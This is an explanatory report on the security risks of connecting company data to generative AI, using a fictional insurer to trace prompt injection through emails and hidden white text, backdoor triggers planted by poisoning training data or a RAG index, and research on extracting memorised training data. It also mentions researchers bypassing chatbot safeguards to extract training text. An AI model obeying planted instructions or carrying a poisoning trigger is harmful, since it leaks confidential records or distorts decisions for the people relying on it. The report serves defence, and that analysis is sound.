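# Security risks of feeding company data into generative AI: poisoning, leakage and tokenisation

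## How company data reaches a generative AI system and what an attacker can do with it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. Text is generated by a large language model, a program that computes what is likely to come next in a passage, one small piece at a time. Companies connect these models to their own records so that the answers fit their business. Each connection sends company data somewhere new and gives an attacker a place to tamper with it or steal some of it.

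The text that goes into a model is its prompt, and the user types only part of it. An application usually adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and often adds documents. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language model applications to this design in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They explain that data and instructions share one channel, so whoever controls some of the data can put instructions in it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if the user had given them.

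Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a body of example text. Pretraining is the first and largest round and uses general text, much of it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of this text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set, such as a company's own records. A company that rents a model can't change its pretraining but can fine-tune it further.

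"Token" in that estimate means a word piece, the unit into which a language model splits text. In data protection, the same word means a stand-in for a sensitive value, such as the random string that replaces a bank account number before the text reaches a model. From here on, this report calls the word piece a *model token* and the stand-in a *substitute token*, and uses *tokenisation* only for replacing sensitive values.

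Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model company documents without further training. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A program cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into an embedding too and searches the document store for the chunks with the closest embeddings. A second model often re-ranks these chunks. The system then puts the best few into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

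The attack surface of such a system is every point where an attacker can put data in or get data out. NIST's glossary entry for *attack surface* is slightly broader and also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect of any kind.

### Four data paths at one insurer

Calder Mutual is a fictional insurer. Its adjusters, the employees who decide claims, use a claims assistant, which is a chat window in the claims software connected to a language model. An outside provider runs the model on its own servers. Only staff can use the assistant. Company data reaches the model, or the provider, along four paths.

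An attacker might want to get bad data into Calder's assistant or confidential data out of it. A claimant who submits a false invoice to make the assistant recommend payment harms integrity, the property that data and answers are what they should be. Stealing a well-known policyholder's medical file for blackmail harms confidentiality, and moving confidential data out of the organisation to an attacker is called exfiltration. A single email can do both kinds of harm if it brings in hidden instructions that make the assistant send a claim file to an outside address.

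**Staff prompts.** An adjuster pastes a claimant's letter and a doctor's report into the chat window and asks for a summary. Both documents have then left Calder. Some of her colleagues do the same with chatbots the company never approved, where Calder cannot see what they sent. A dishonest employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen password, could abuse this path by putting questions to the assistant and reading the replies. The claimant could also abuse it without access to the assistant, by adding white text to the white page of his letter, which the model can read but the adjuster cannot see.

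**Fine-tuning on old claims.** Calder has fine-tuned the model on ten years of closed claims so that its drafts match the way the company decides claims. No adjuster can open those files through the assistant, but a model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better when the attacker's starting text is more specific. Someone who already knows a claimant's name and the date of the accident therefore has a better chance of extracting other details of the claim.

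Attackers can use the same path for data poisoning, which means planting text in training data or a document store to make a model behave as they want. Claimants and adjusters wrote the closed files, and a contractor may have assembled the training set. Any of them could try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. A garage that sends Calder hundreds of invoices a year might try to make its name the trigger for generous estimates. Less likely attackers are a stranger whose web posts end up in the model's pretraining text and the model's supplier, who could deliver it with a backdoor already in place.

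For questions about current cases, the assistant uses RAG over an index of the policy wordings, the internal guidelines and the claims department's mailbox. Anyone who knows the claims address can add text to this index by sending an email, and an employee can add a false guideline by saving it to the shared drive. A planted document that ranks high for a common question can change the answer every adjuster gets. The index can also leak data. For example, it may hold a fraud investigator's messages about a colleague, who can read them through the assistant if the search doesn't check what each user is allowed to see.

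**The provider's logs.** Each request leaves Calder as a complete prompt containing the system prompt, the adjuster's question and the retrieved passages. The provider can store the prompt and the answer for billing or to look for abuse. The provider's staff may then be able to read them, and so may anyone who breaks into the provider. An intruder would not need to know anything about Calder or trick the model. If the provider or Calder later trains a model on the logs, any text in them that an attacker typed or mailed becomes training data.

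Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, explain that such paths are worth treating separately because leakage from each source, whether the model's weights, its prompt, a document store or logs, needs a different defence. A method that stops a model from memorising old claims does not stop an index from showing the fraud investigator's mail to everyone, and strict access rules on the index do not protect a password that a developer wrote into the system prompt.

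### Why more data widens the attack surface

Suppose Calder's index at first holds only policy wordings written by a few lawyers, and the company then adds the claims mailbox. Now any customer, garage, hospital or spammer can add text to the index by sending an email. A passage from a stranger's email, which previously sat in one mailbox until one person read it, can appear in the prompt of any adjuster whose question resembles it. In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, an opinion piece by a practitioner, RK (2026) argues that an attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to something the model will eventually read, such as a support ticket or a shared document. Mu and colleagues observe that if a system also indexes web pages, the attacker can post the text publicly and wait for the crawler to collect it.

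An instruction planted in a document store can also affect every later answer that draws on it, whereas one typed into a chat lasts only for that session, as Invicti, a security vendor, notes in its commentary on current industry guidance.

A claimant's letter can also exist in several copies: in the mailbox, as chunks in the index, as embeddings, in the prompt sent to the provider, in the provider's log and in the file of training examples. The model's weights may have memorised parts of it too. Embeddings count as copies because attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them, which Mu and colleagues list as a separate threat. If the claimant asks Calder to erase the letter, deleting the email removes only one of these copies.

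Using a single interface to search several data stores creates another risk. Calder used to keep claims, personnel files and fraud investigations in separate programs with separate logins, so a stolen password exposed only one of them. An assistant that can search all three needs an account with access to all three, so any security failure in the assistant now puts all of that data at risk.

The risk depends less on how much data a company feeds the system than on who can write to that data and who can query it. A thousand more policy wordings from the same lawyers would add little risk. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of 38 attacks and 41 risks, drawn from 43 publications. Of the 38 attacks, 16 enter where the system takes in documents, and 14 of those are poisoning attacks. Four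 of the poisoning risks become less likely if a company indexes only documents from internal sources. Three confidentiality risks become more serious if the model runs in a provider's cloud, as Calder's does.

These counts show where researchers have looked, but they are weak evidence of how often companies suffer each attack, since 31 of the 43 publications are papers about attacks and a single person did the coding. The advice about internal sources also needs care at an insurer, because outsiders wrote a large part of every Calder claim file, even though the company would naturally call those files internal.

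### How NIST and OWASP classify the risks

NIST's taxonomy, which recurs throughout the literature, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An attacker may try to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong output (an integrity violation) or get at restricted information (a privacy compromise, which includes what this report calls harm to confidentiality). Misuse, such as getting a model to help with something its owner forbids, is a further category. The taxonomy lists supply chain attacks, such as those that use a tampered model, separately.

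Vassilev and colleagues also sort attackers by what they control, which is more useful for tracing data paths. An attacker with *training data control* can insert or change training examples, one with *query access* can send prompts and see the answers, and one with *model control* can alter the model's weights. *Resource control* means being able to change documents or web pages that the system will take in while it runs. Calder's claimant has this kind of control as soon as he sends an email.

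The other classification comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks are a common reference for developers. OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for language model applications in August. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
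3. excessive agency (an AI system with more permissions or autonomy than its task requires)
4. supply chain
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service)
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure (leaks of system prompts and other background text)
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

For this edition, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against thousands of recorded incidents. The experts rank prompt injection first, but it would not make the top ten by incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to stop prompt injection, so that few successful cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried,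 and the incident record is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The second-place ranking of sensitive information disclosure is better supported, because expert opinion and incidents agree closely.

Applied to Calder's four paths, the two schemes line up roughly like this:

| Data path | What the attacker controls (NIST) | Main OWASP 2026 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff prompts | Query access; resource control if the pasted text comes from outside | 1, 2, 8 |
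| Fine-tuning on old claims | Training data control; model control if the supplier tampered with the model; query access to extract records | 2, 4, 5 |
| Index of policies and mail | Resource control to plant text; query access to extract it | 1, 2, 5, 9 |
| Provider's logs | None of the four | 2 |

The last row has no NIST capability because NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way machine learning works. An attacker reads logs through an ordinary break-in or by abusing their position, so a company that used the taxonomy as its only checklist would miss the logs.

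Sources differ in how they number and name these risks. Many papers, including those by Nouyep and colleagues and by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, cite the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. In that edition, as Invicti sets out, supply chain was third and data and model poisoning fourth, so an entry number is unclear without its year. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for training data and classes a planted RAG document as indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the text comes from a third party rather than the user. Research on RAG mostly uses "poisoning" for both, which is also the sense used here. A false guideline in Calder's index is data poisoning, while an email in the same index containing instructions for the assistant is prompt injection.

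## What employees send in prompts and where it goes

Staff prompts are the simplest of Calder's four data paths, because an employee needs only copy and paste to send confidential text to a model. An adjuster who wants a summary of a claims file might paste in the claimant's letter, the doctor's report and a bank account number. What happens to the file next depends largely on whether she uses a personal or a business account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has different terms for each, and other large providers make a similar distinction.

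### From the browser to the provider's servers

A browser extension can copy the file while it is still on her computer. Extensions are small add-on programs that can often read everything on a page, including a chat. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecoms company's annual study of security incidents, found that in the average company more than 15% of users have AI extensions that the company has not authorised. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with millions of users, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and passing the conversations to a data broker. An adjuster with that extension would have leaked the claims file even if she had used an approved account.

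The browser encrypts the text in transit, so someone listening on the network cannot read it. OpenAI also encrypts the conversations it stores for business customers. But a model works on readable text, so the provider's systems have to decrypt the file to summarise it, and encryption does not stop people with legitimate or stolen access to those systems from reading it. For consumer services, OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere.

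### How long the provider keeps the file and who can read it

OpenAI's terms in late 2026 set out three ways of handling the same file. The last column of the table covers the API, which lets a company's own software, such as Calder's claims assistant, send requests to a model.

| | Personal ChatGPT account | Company ChatGPT workspace | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI train on it? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
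| How long does OpenAI keep it? | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; Enterprise customers can set their own limit of 90 days or more | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, unless OpenAI has approved zero retention |
| What can extend this? | Security or legal reasons; OpenAI can also keep chats it has already de-identified | Legal requirements | Legal requirements, or a need to protect the service or other people from harm |

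The workspace deletion period comes from OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory. IntuitionLabs quotes the API terms in a guide for life-science companies.

Deleting a chat doesn't erase it immediately. ChatGPT's "temporary chat" setting keeps a conversation out of the user's history and training, but OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

People may read the file too. OpenAI lets a limited number of its staff and outside contractors see consumer content when they investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or improve its models. A user who opts out of training rules out only the last of these reasons. OpenAI restricts and logs this access, and tells users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use.

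Opting out of training applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If the adjuster pastes the file on Monday and opts out on Tuesday, OpenAI may still train on Monday's chat. The company takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but some could remain, and a model can memorise and repeat it. For business customers, OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on their inputs or outputs unless they opt in.

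Other providers had similar arrangements in 2025, though they kept data for different periods. In August, Anthropic changed the consumer terms of its chatbot Claude so that it could train on chats if the user allowed it. It extended the retention period for those chats to up to five years and left the period at 30 days for other consumers. Business customers were exempt. Google let human reviewers read some chats from its consumer Gemini app and kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Microsoft did not train its foundation models on prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software.

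A court can override the deletion periods. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts, the Team plan for small businesses (now called Business) and ordinary API traffic. OpenAI said it did not cover Enterprise customers or API customers with zero retention. The duty to save new chats ended that September. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld this order in January 2026.

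For Calder, the order meant that a copy of a chat could remain even after an adjuster followed every on-screen instruction to delete it. The order also affected some business plans but not others. It applied to a small firm on the Team plan, even though that plan came with a promise not to train on the firm's data.

### Incidents in which chats got out

The best-known workplace case is from Samsung, whose semiconductor division let its engineers use ChatGPT in spring 2023. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported three leaks. One engineer pasted in source code from a faulty database to find the error, and another did the same with code for detecting defective equipment. A third employee submitted a transcript of an internal meeting to have it turned into minutes. Samsung then limited the length of prompts and in May banned generative AI tools on company devices. The data had left Samsung's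 control, but no report showed that a competitor or other outsider obtained it.

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but Wiz could not establish whether anyone else had found it first. The Calder example involved the same risk from a provider's logs.

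Users have also published chats without realising it. ChatGPT lets users create a web link to a conversation, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that let search engines find the linked page. That July, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google, some with personal details about health and work. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button had created public pages without warning users that search engines could list them. An adjuster who shared her summary with a colleague this way would have published the claimant's medical details. Neither case required an attacker, and better encryption or a shorter log period would not have prevented either exposure.

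### What the counts of blocked prompts measure

These incidents cannot show how often employees send confidential data to chatbots. The largest published count comes from Zscaler, whose cloud service inspects traffic between its customers' staff and the internet. Its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) covers 989.3 billion AI transactions from about 9,000 organisations in 2025. It reports that 18,033 terabytes of data were transferred to AI applications, 93% more than in 2024.

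Both figures describe traffic in general. The transactions include those that customers blocked, and the 18,033 terabytes include harmless text as well as secrets. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) presented the 93% as growth in sensitive data, which Zscaler did not measure. Zscaler first reported 91% growth in transactions, then corrected the figure in its press release to 83% in February (Zscaler, 2026).

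A third figure concerns sensitive data more directly. Zscaler counted 410 million ChatGPT-related violations of data loss prevention (DLP) rules from June to December 2025. DLP software inspects outgoing data and flags or blocks what breaks a company's rules. Codeium, an AI coding tool, came second with 242 million violations, and Microsoft Copilot had fewer than 2 million.

Zscaler counts a violation when a policy stops sensitive information from leaving through an AI application, so the 410 million violations are blocked attempts. They show that employees often try to send text that matches a rule, and they suggest that similar text gets through at companies without software that blocks it. They do not show that an outsider saw any of it.

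Some will also be false alarms, because the software matches patterns without interpreting what a number or name means in context. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, calculated from the others, so software can reject most strings that merely look like card numbers, but a random 16-digit string still has a one-in-ten chance of passing. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so software has to rely on their format and on nearby words. Names are harder still, and "name leakage" tops Zscaler's list of violation types, ahead of Social Security numbers. At an insurer, almost any useful question about a claim contains a name, and whether that breaks a rule depends on how the company wrote the rule.

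Spread over 9,000 organisations, the 410 million violations come to more than 200 a day at each. ChatGPT had about 120 billion transactions in the full year, so if traffic was even from month to month, there was roughly one violation for every 170 transactions. Zscaler reports that ChatGPT violations rose 99% in a year, but AI traffic as a whole rose nearly as fast, so most of that increase could come from greater use rather than more careless employees.

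Zscaler sells the blocking software, and it writes that the data would have been exposed without the software. This gives the company a commercial reason to describe a blocked paste as a leak narrowly avoided, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Outsiders can't check a sample of the violations.

BlackFog, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 400 people who make IT security decisions at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. In it, 47% reported that sensitive data had been exposed through AI tools (BlackFog, *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*, 2026). *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 77% of those who reported an exposure said a company-approved tool was involved.

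In a survey, "exposure" is a weaker claim than a confirmed breach, and security managers may disagree about whether an adjuster who pastes a medical report into an approved assistant has exposed it. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) also reports that only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. The true share could be higher or lower than 47%. BlackFog, like Zscaler, sells controls on what employees send to AI tools.

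### Evidence of actual harm

Verizon uses a stricter standard, counting an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. The 2026 edition of its report analyses more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate computer break-ins, so the results depend less on any one vendor's customers.

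Verizon's findings about employees and chatbots come mostly from data loss prevention (DLP) records rather than its breach cases. Use of unapproved AI services, known as shadow AI, was the third most common non-malicious insider action in those records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Among 858,440 DLP events aimed at generative AI tools, source code was the most common data type by a wide margin, and 3.2% of events involved research or technical documents. This is good evidence that valuable material reaches AI services, but it does not show how often anyone misuses it.

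For comparison, insiders deliberately misusing their access accounted for just under 4% of the confirmed breaches in Verizon's data, and employee mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong person, for nearly 9%. Exploited software flaws were the most common way in for outside attackers, at 31%. These dangers are better documented than those from chatbots and still need a share of a company's security funding.

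Shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), more than double the share a year earlier, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure does not measure how likely a breach is at an average company. It also does not show that shadow AI caused the incidents. Nearly half of all employees use AI regularly, so unapproved tools will turn up in many incidents that had another cause.

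The cost figures have a similar weakness, because companies that lose track of their AI tools may also lose track of other things, which would raise the cost of a breach even if the AI played no part. In IBM's 2025 edition, breaches involving unauthorised AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about 4% more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. VentureBeat (2025) incorrectly gave the difference as nearly 16%.

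*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users let researchers record in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Personally identifying information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes the whole letter, including the names and addresses. The paper also found sensitive subjects, such as drug use and sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss.

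These were volunteers who knew that others would see their chats, and many were not at work, so the percentages do not apply to Calder. Calder's employees probably do paste text in a similar way, though. An adjuster who wants a summary of a doctor's report has little reason to remove the patient's address first, and has to leave the diagnosis in for the summary to be useful.

These sources establish that employees send confidential data to AI services on a large scale, but they contain much less evidence that outsiders then get hold of it. That may be partly because such leaks are rare and partly because a company without a record of what it sent would struggle to trace a leak back to a prompt.

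### What each defence stops

**Bans.** A company can block AI sites on its own devices and network, as Samsung did. This stops employees from pasting data into those sites at work, but they can still photograph a screen or retype a passage on their phones. Only 54% of BlackFog's respondents said they could block or restrict unapproved AI tools. Zscaler's customers blocked 39% of AI transactions in 2025. Banks and insurers accounted for 39% of the blocked transactions but only 23% of the traffic. Customers blocked about half of all transactions with Grammarly, a writing assistant that checks text as people type, but only about 5% of those with ChatGPT. These figures cover only monitored traffic, and no comparable figure shows how many employees gave up or switched to a device the company cannot see.

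**DLP blocking.** DLP software can let the adjuster use ChatGPT but stop a message that contains a bank account number. To do this, it has to read the message on her computer or decrypt her traffic on the way out. It works best on data with a fixed form, such as card numbers, or on exact copies of documents the company has registered. A paragraph that describes an unusual injury without naming the patient may pass. Stricter rules catch more of these cases but also interrupt more legitimate work. Some products replace the sensitive values and send the rest of the message.

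Zscaler warns that AI features built into everyday business programs, such as summaries and suggestions, can also send company data to a model without the monitoring that a separate chatbot gets. A rule written for ChatGPT's web address will not cover them. Zscaler's count of millions of blocked attempts is the closest evidence to a measured effect of DLP. A proper test would compare leaks at similar companies with and without the software, or at least report how many sensitive prompts it missed and how many harmless ones it blocked.

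**Approved business accounts** change what the provider may do with a file, most importantly by excluding it from training by default. The file still leaves the company and stays in the chat history until someone deletes it. Employees who use other accounts don't get this protection. In Verizon's data, 67% of users who reached AI services from company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at least once every 15 days rose from 15% to 45%. If both percentages describe the same group, the share of all employees using AI through non-corporate accounts nearly tripled, from about 11% to 30%. The amount of data going through those accounts has probably grown as well.

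Written policies alone do little to close this gap. Of BlackFog's respondents, 98% had an AI usage policy, and 35% had a written list of what staff must not put in prompts but no technical way to enforce it.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. An intruder who breaks into the provider next month would find no old claims files, and the 2025 court order showed that a provider can't easily preserve logs it doesn't keep. According to IntuitionLabs, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for every API customer by default, and customers need separate approval for zero retention. Zero retention does not protect the data from an extension in the adjuster's browser or from an attacker who is inside the provider's systems while the request is running. It also doesn't cover copies that Calder's own assistant saves. If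 Calder logs every prompt to check the quality of its summaries, the claims file is stored on Calder's servers instead of the provider's.

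## How a model trained on company data can reveal it

Calder can delete a stored prompt, but it has much less control over what its model learned from ten years of closed claims, because fine-tuning spreads that information across the weights. The model can reproduce some of it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the model assigns a training sequence a higher probability than general patterns of language would explain.

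### Why training stores exact text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next token more likely. For most text, general patterns are enough. A model trained on many claims learns that "the ambulance took the claimant to" usually comes before the name of a hospital. But no general pattern predicts a claimant's phone number, so training can only make the number more likely by encoding it in the weights.

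Each additional copy of the number in the training set pushes the weights in the same direction, and so does each additional pass over the training set, called an epoch. Pretraining often uses a single epoch, whereas fine-tuning usually uses several, and one of the experiments below used up to 25.

Larger models also memorise more. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested 1,000 passages that each appeared once in a public pretraining collection. They gave each model the first half of a passage, generated 20 continuations and kept the most probable. That continuation matched the real second half exactly in 20% of cases for a model with 125 million weights and in 71% for one with 6 billion. The passages came from a benchmark of text chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so these rates are far above average.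 Estimates for training text in general run from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

### Extraction

An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce its training text. In the usual test, researchers take a sequence of 100 model tokens from the training data, enter the first 50 and check whether the model continues with the other 50. The extraction rate is the share of tested sequences that the model completes correctly.

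With shorter targets, a match may just be a good guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model try to produce the last 10 model tokens of Wikipedia passages. It succeeded on about 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also on about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. This matters for personal data because a city or an email address is short and often guessable.

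Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2021 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text and picked out the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, which yielded hundreds of exact training sequences. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. They also found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding normally and output training text.

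Commercial models could still be made to reproduce training text in 2025. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Newer models also memorise training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a coding benchmark after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost exactly.

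Popular novels and public code exist in many copies online, unlike a claim file. Experiments on fine-tuned models are closer to Calder's situation. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, repeating some up to 50 times. They then entered the text that came before each one and checked whether the model produced the address or number. The table gives extraction rates for three of their four models, all with one or two billion weights.

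| Copies in the training set | Gemma-2-2B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 16.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 64.4% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% |

Gemma-3-1B looks much safer than the others here, but that result depends on the training settings. When Noor and colleagues chose settings for each model to get the best task performance, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 30% of the values that appeared once in the training data and 94% of those that appeared ten times. A company can't rely on a finding of low leakage if it trains the model with different settings.

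Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Even among phone numbers that appeared only once in the emails, they recovered 34% from one model and 45% from the other. The emails have been public for years, so some of the numbers may already have been in the models' pretraining data.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) avoided that problem by adding invented personal details to real medical and legal questions. Their attacker knows a person's name and produces a ranked list of guesses. On the medical data, the correct email address was among the top 50 guesses for 15.9% of people, compared with 7.9% for the same model before fine-tuning. The 7.9% is so high because many addresses can be guessed from the name. Dates of birth can't,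 and they were in the top 50 only 0.2% of the time. The attack also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers fine-tuned and queried through Google's API. Fine-tuning raised that model's share for email from 5.5% to 13.2%.

The one experiment on real private records found much less leakage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Given the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, the fine-tuned model correctly completed fewer than one name per training run on average. With the name's first letter added, it got about 46 right, but these were only 14 different names, and the model had completed 15 different names before fine-tuning. How often a name appeared poorly predicted whether it leaked.

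The type of training probably explains much of the difference. The hospital model read names in its input but learned to write treatment plans that did not contain them. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output email addresses and phone numbers, and Furukawa and Oprea made sure that personal details appeared in the model's answers. Calder's model learns to draft claims correspondence, which is full of names, addresses and payment details, so it is closer to the experiments with more leakage.

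### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker must already have the record or something close to it, but the answer can still be sensitive. If Calder trained a model only on suspected frauds, learning that a claimant's letter was in the training set would reveal that Calder had suspected him.

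The attack usually starts with the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text. The attacker compares the model's loss on the record with that of one or more reference models, which are similar but were not trained on the record. An unusually low loss by comparison suggests that the record was in the training set.

The common measure of an attack's success is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training record gets a higher membership score than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models to test a strong version of the attack. AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the normal way, with a single pass over the data. In a separate run of ten passes, it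 rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Fine-tuned models are more exposed. An attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets. On one of them, it identified 19.8% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of outside records. At these rates, if an attacker tested 10,000 records and 100 of them were in the training set, the attack would flag about 20 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so only about one in six flagged records would be from the training set.

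A record that is easy to detect as training data is not necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. Even the most extractable of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence. An audit that tests only for detection or only for extraction can therefore miss the other risk.

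### Who could attack Calder's model

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who has this at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a known passage | A way to enter text and read the answer, plus the words before the secret | Any adjuster, or someone with a stolen password |
| Ranked guesses about a named person | The name and the model's probabilities for each model token | Developers with API access, if the provider supplies probabilities; the provider's staff |
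| Membership inference | The record, the model's probabilities for it and usually a reference model | The same people |

When an adjuster tries the first attack, the assistant's system prompt and retrieved passages may also steer the model away from completing the text. If a phone number does appear, she can't easily tell whether it is real. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the model's confidence separates correct numbers from invented ones well, with an AUC of about 0.91, but a chat window doesn't show that confidence.

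Claimants can't query the model, so for now the main danger is that staff could see closed files they have no permission to open. This would change if Calder used the same model in a customer chatbot.

Researchers carried out all the extractions described here as tests, using public text, invented details or records that stayed inside the hospital. None of these papers documents an outsider getting a company's secret out of a fine-tuned model. Such a leak would be hard to notice, because an answer containing a real account number looks like any other answer unless someone checks it against the training files.

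### Removing duplicates and limiting passes

Removing duplicates before training is inexpensive, and the table above suggests a large benefit: Gemma-2-2B's rate fell from 88% with ten copies to below 1% with one. But software that deletes identical documents will miss a bank account number that appears in twenty different letters, so Calder would also have to search for repeated values. Even a single copy can be enough for a model to reveal the data, as the Enron result shows.

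Training on the data fewer times also reduces leakage. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC for membership inference was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. Stopping training when predictions on unseen examples no longer improve, as companies often do, is not enough to prevent leakage. Furukawa and Oprea chose their model at that point, after five passes, and could still extract email addresses from it.

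### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

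Adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If both ε (epsilon) and δ were zero, the record would have no effect and the model could learn nothing from it. A larger ε allows the record more influence and gives it less protection.

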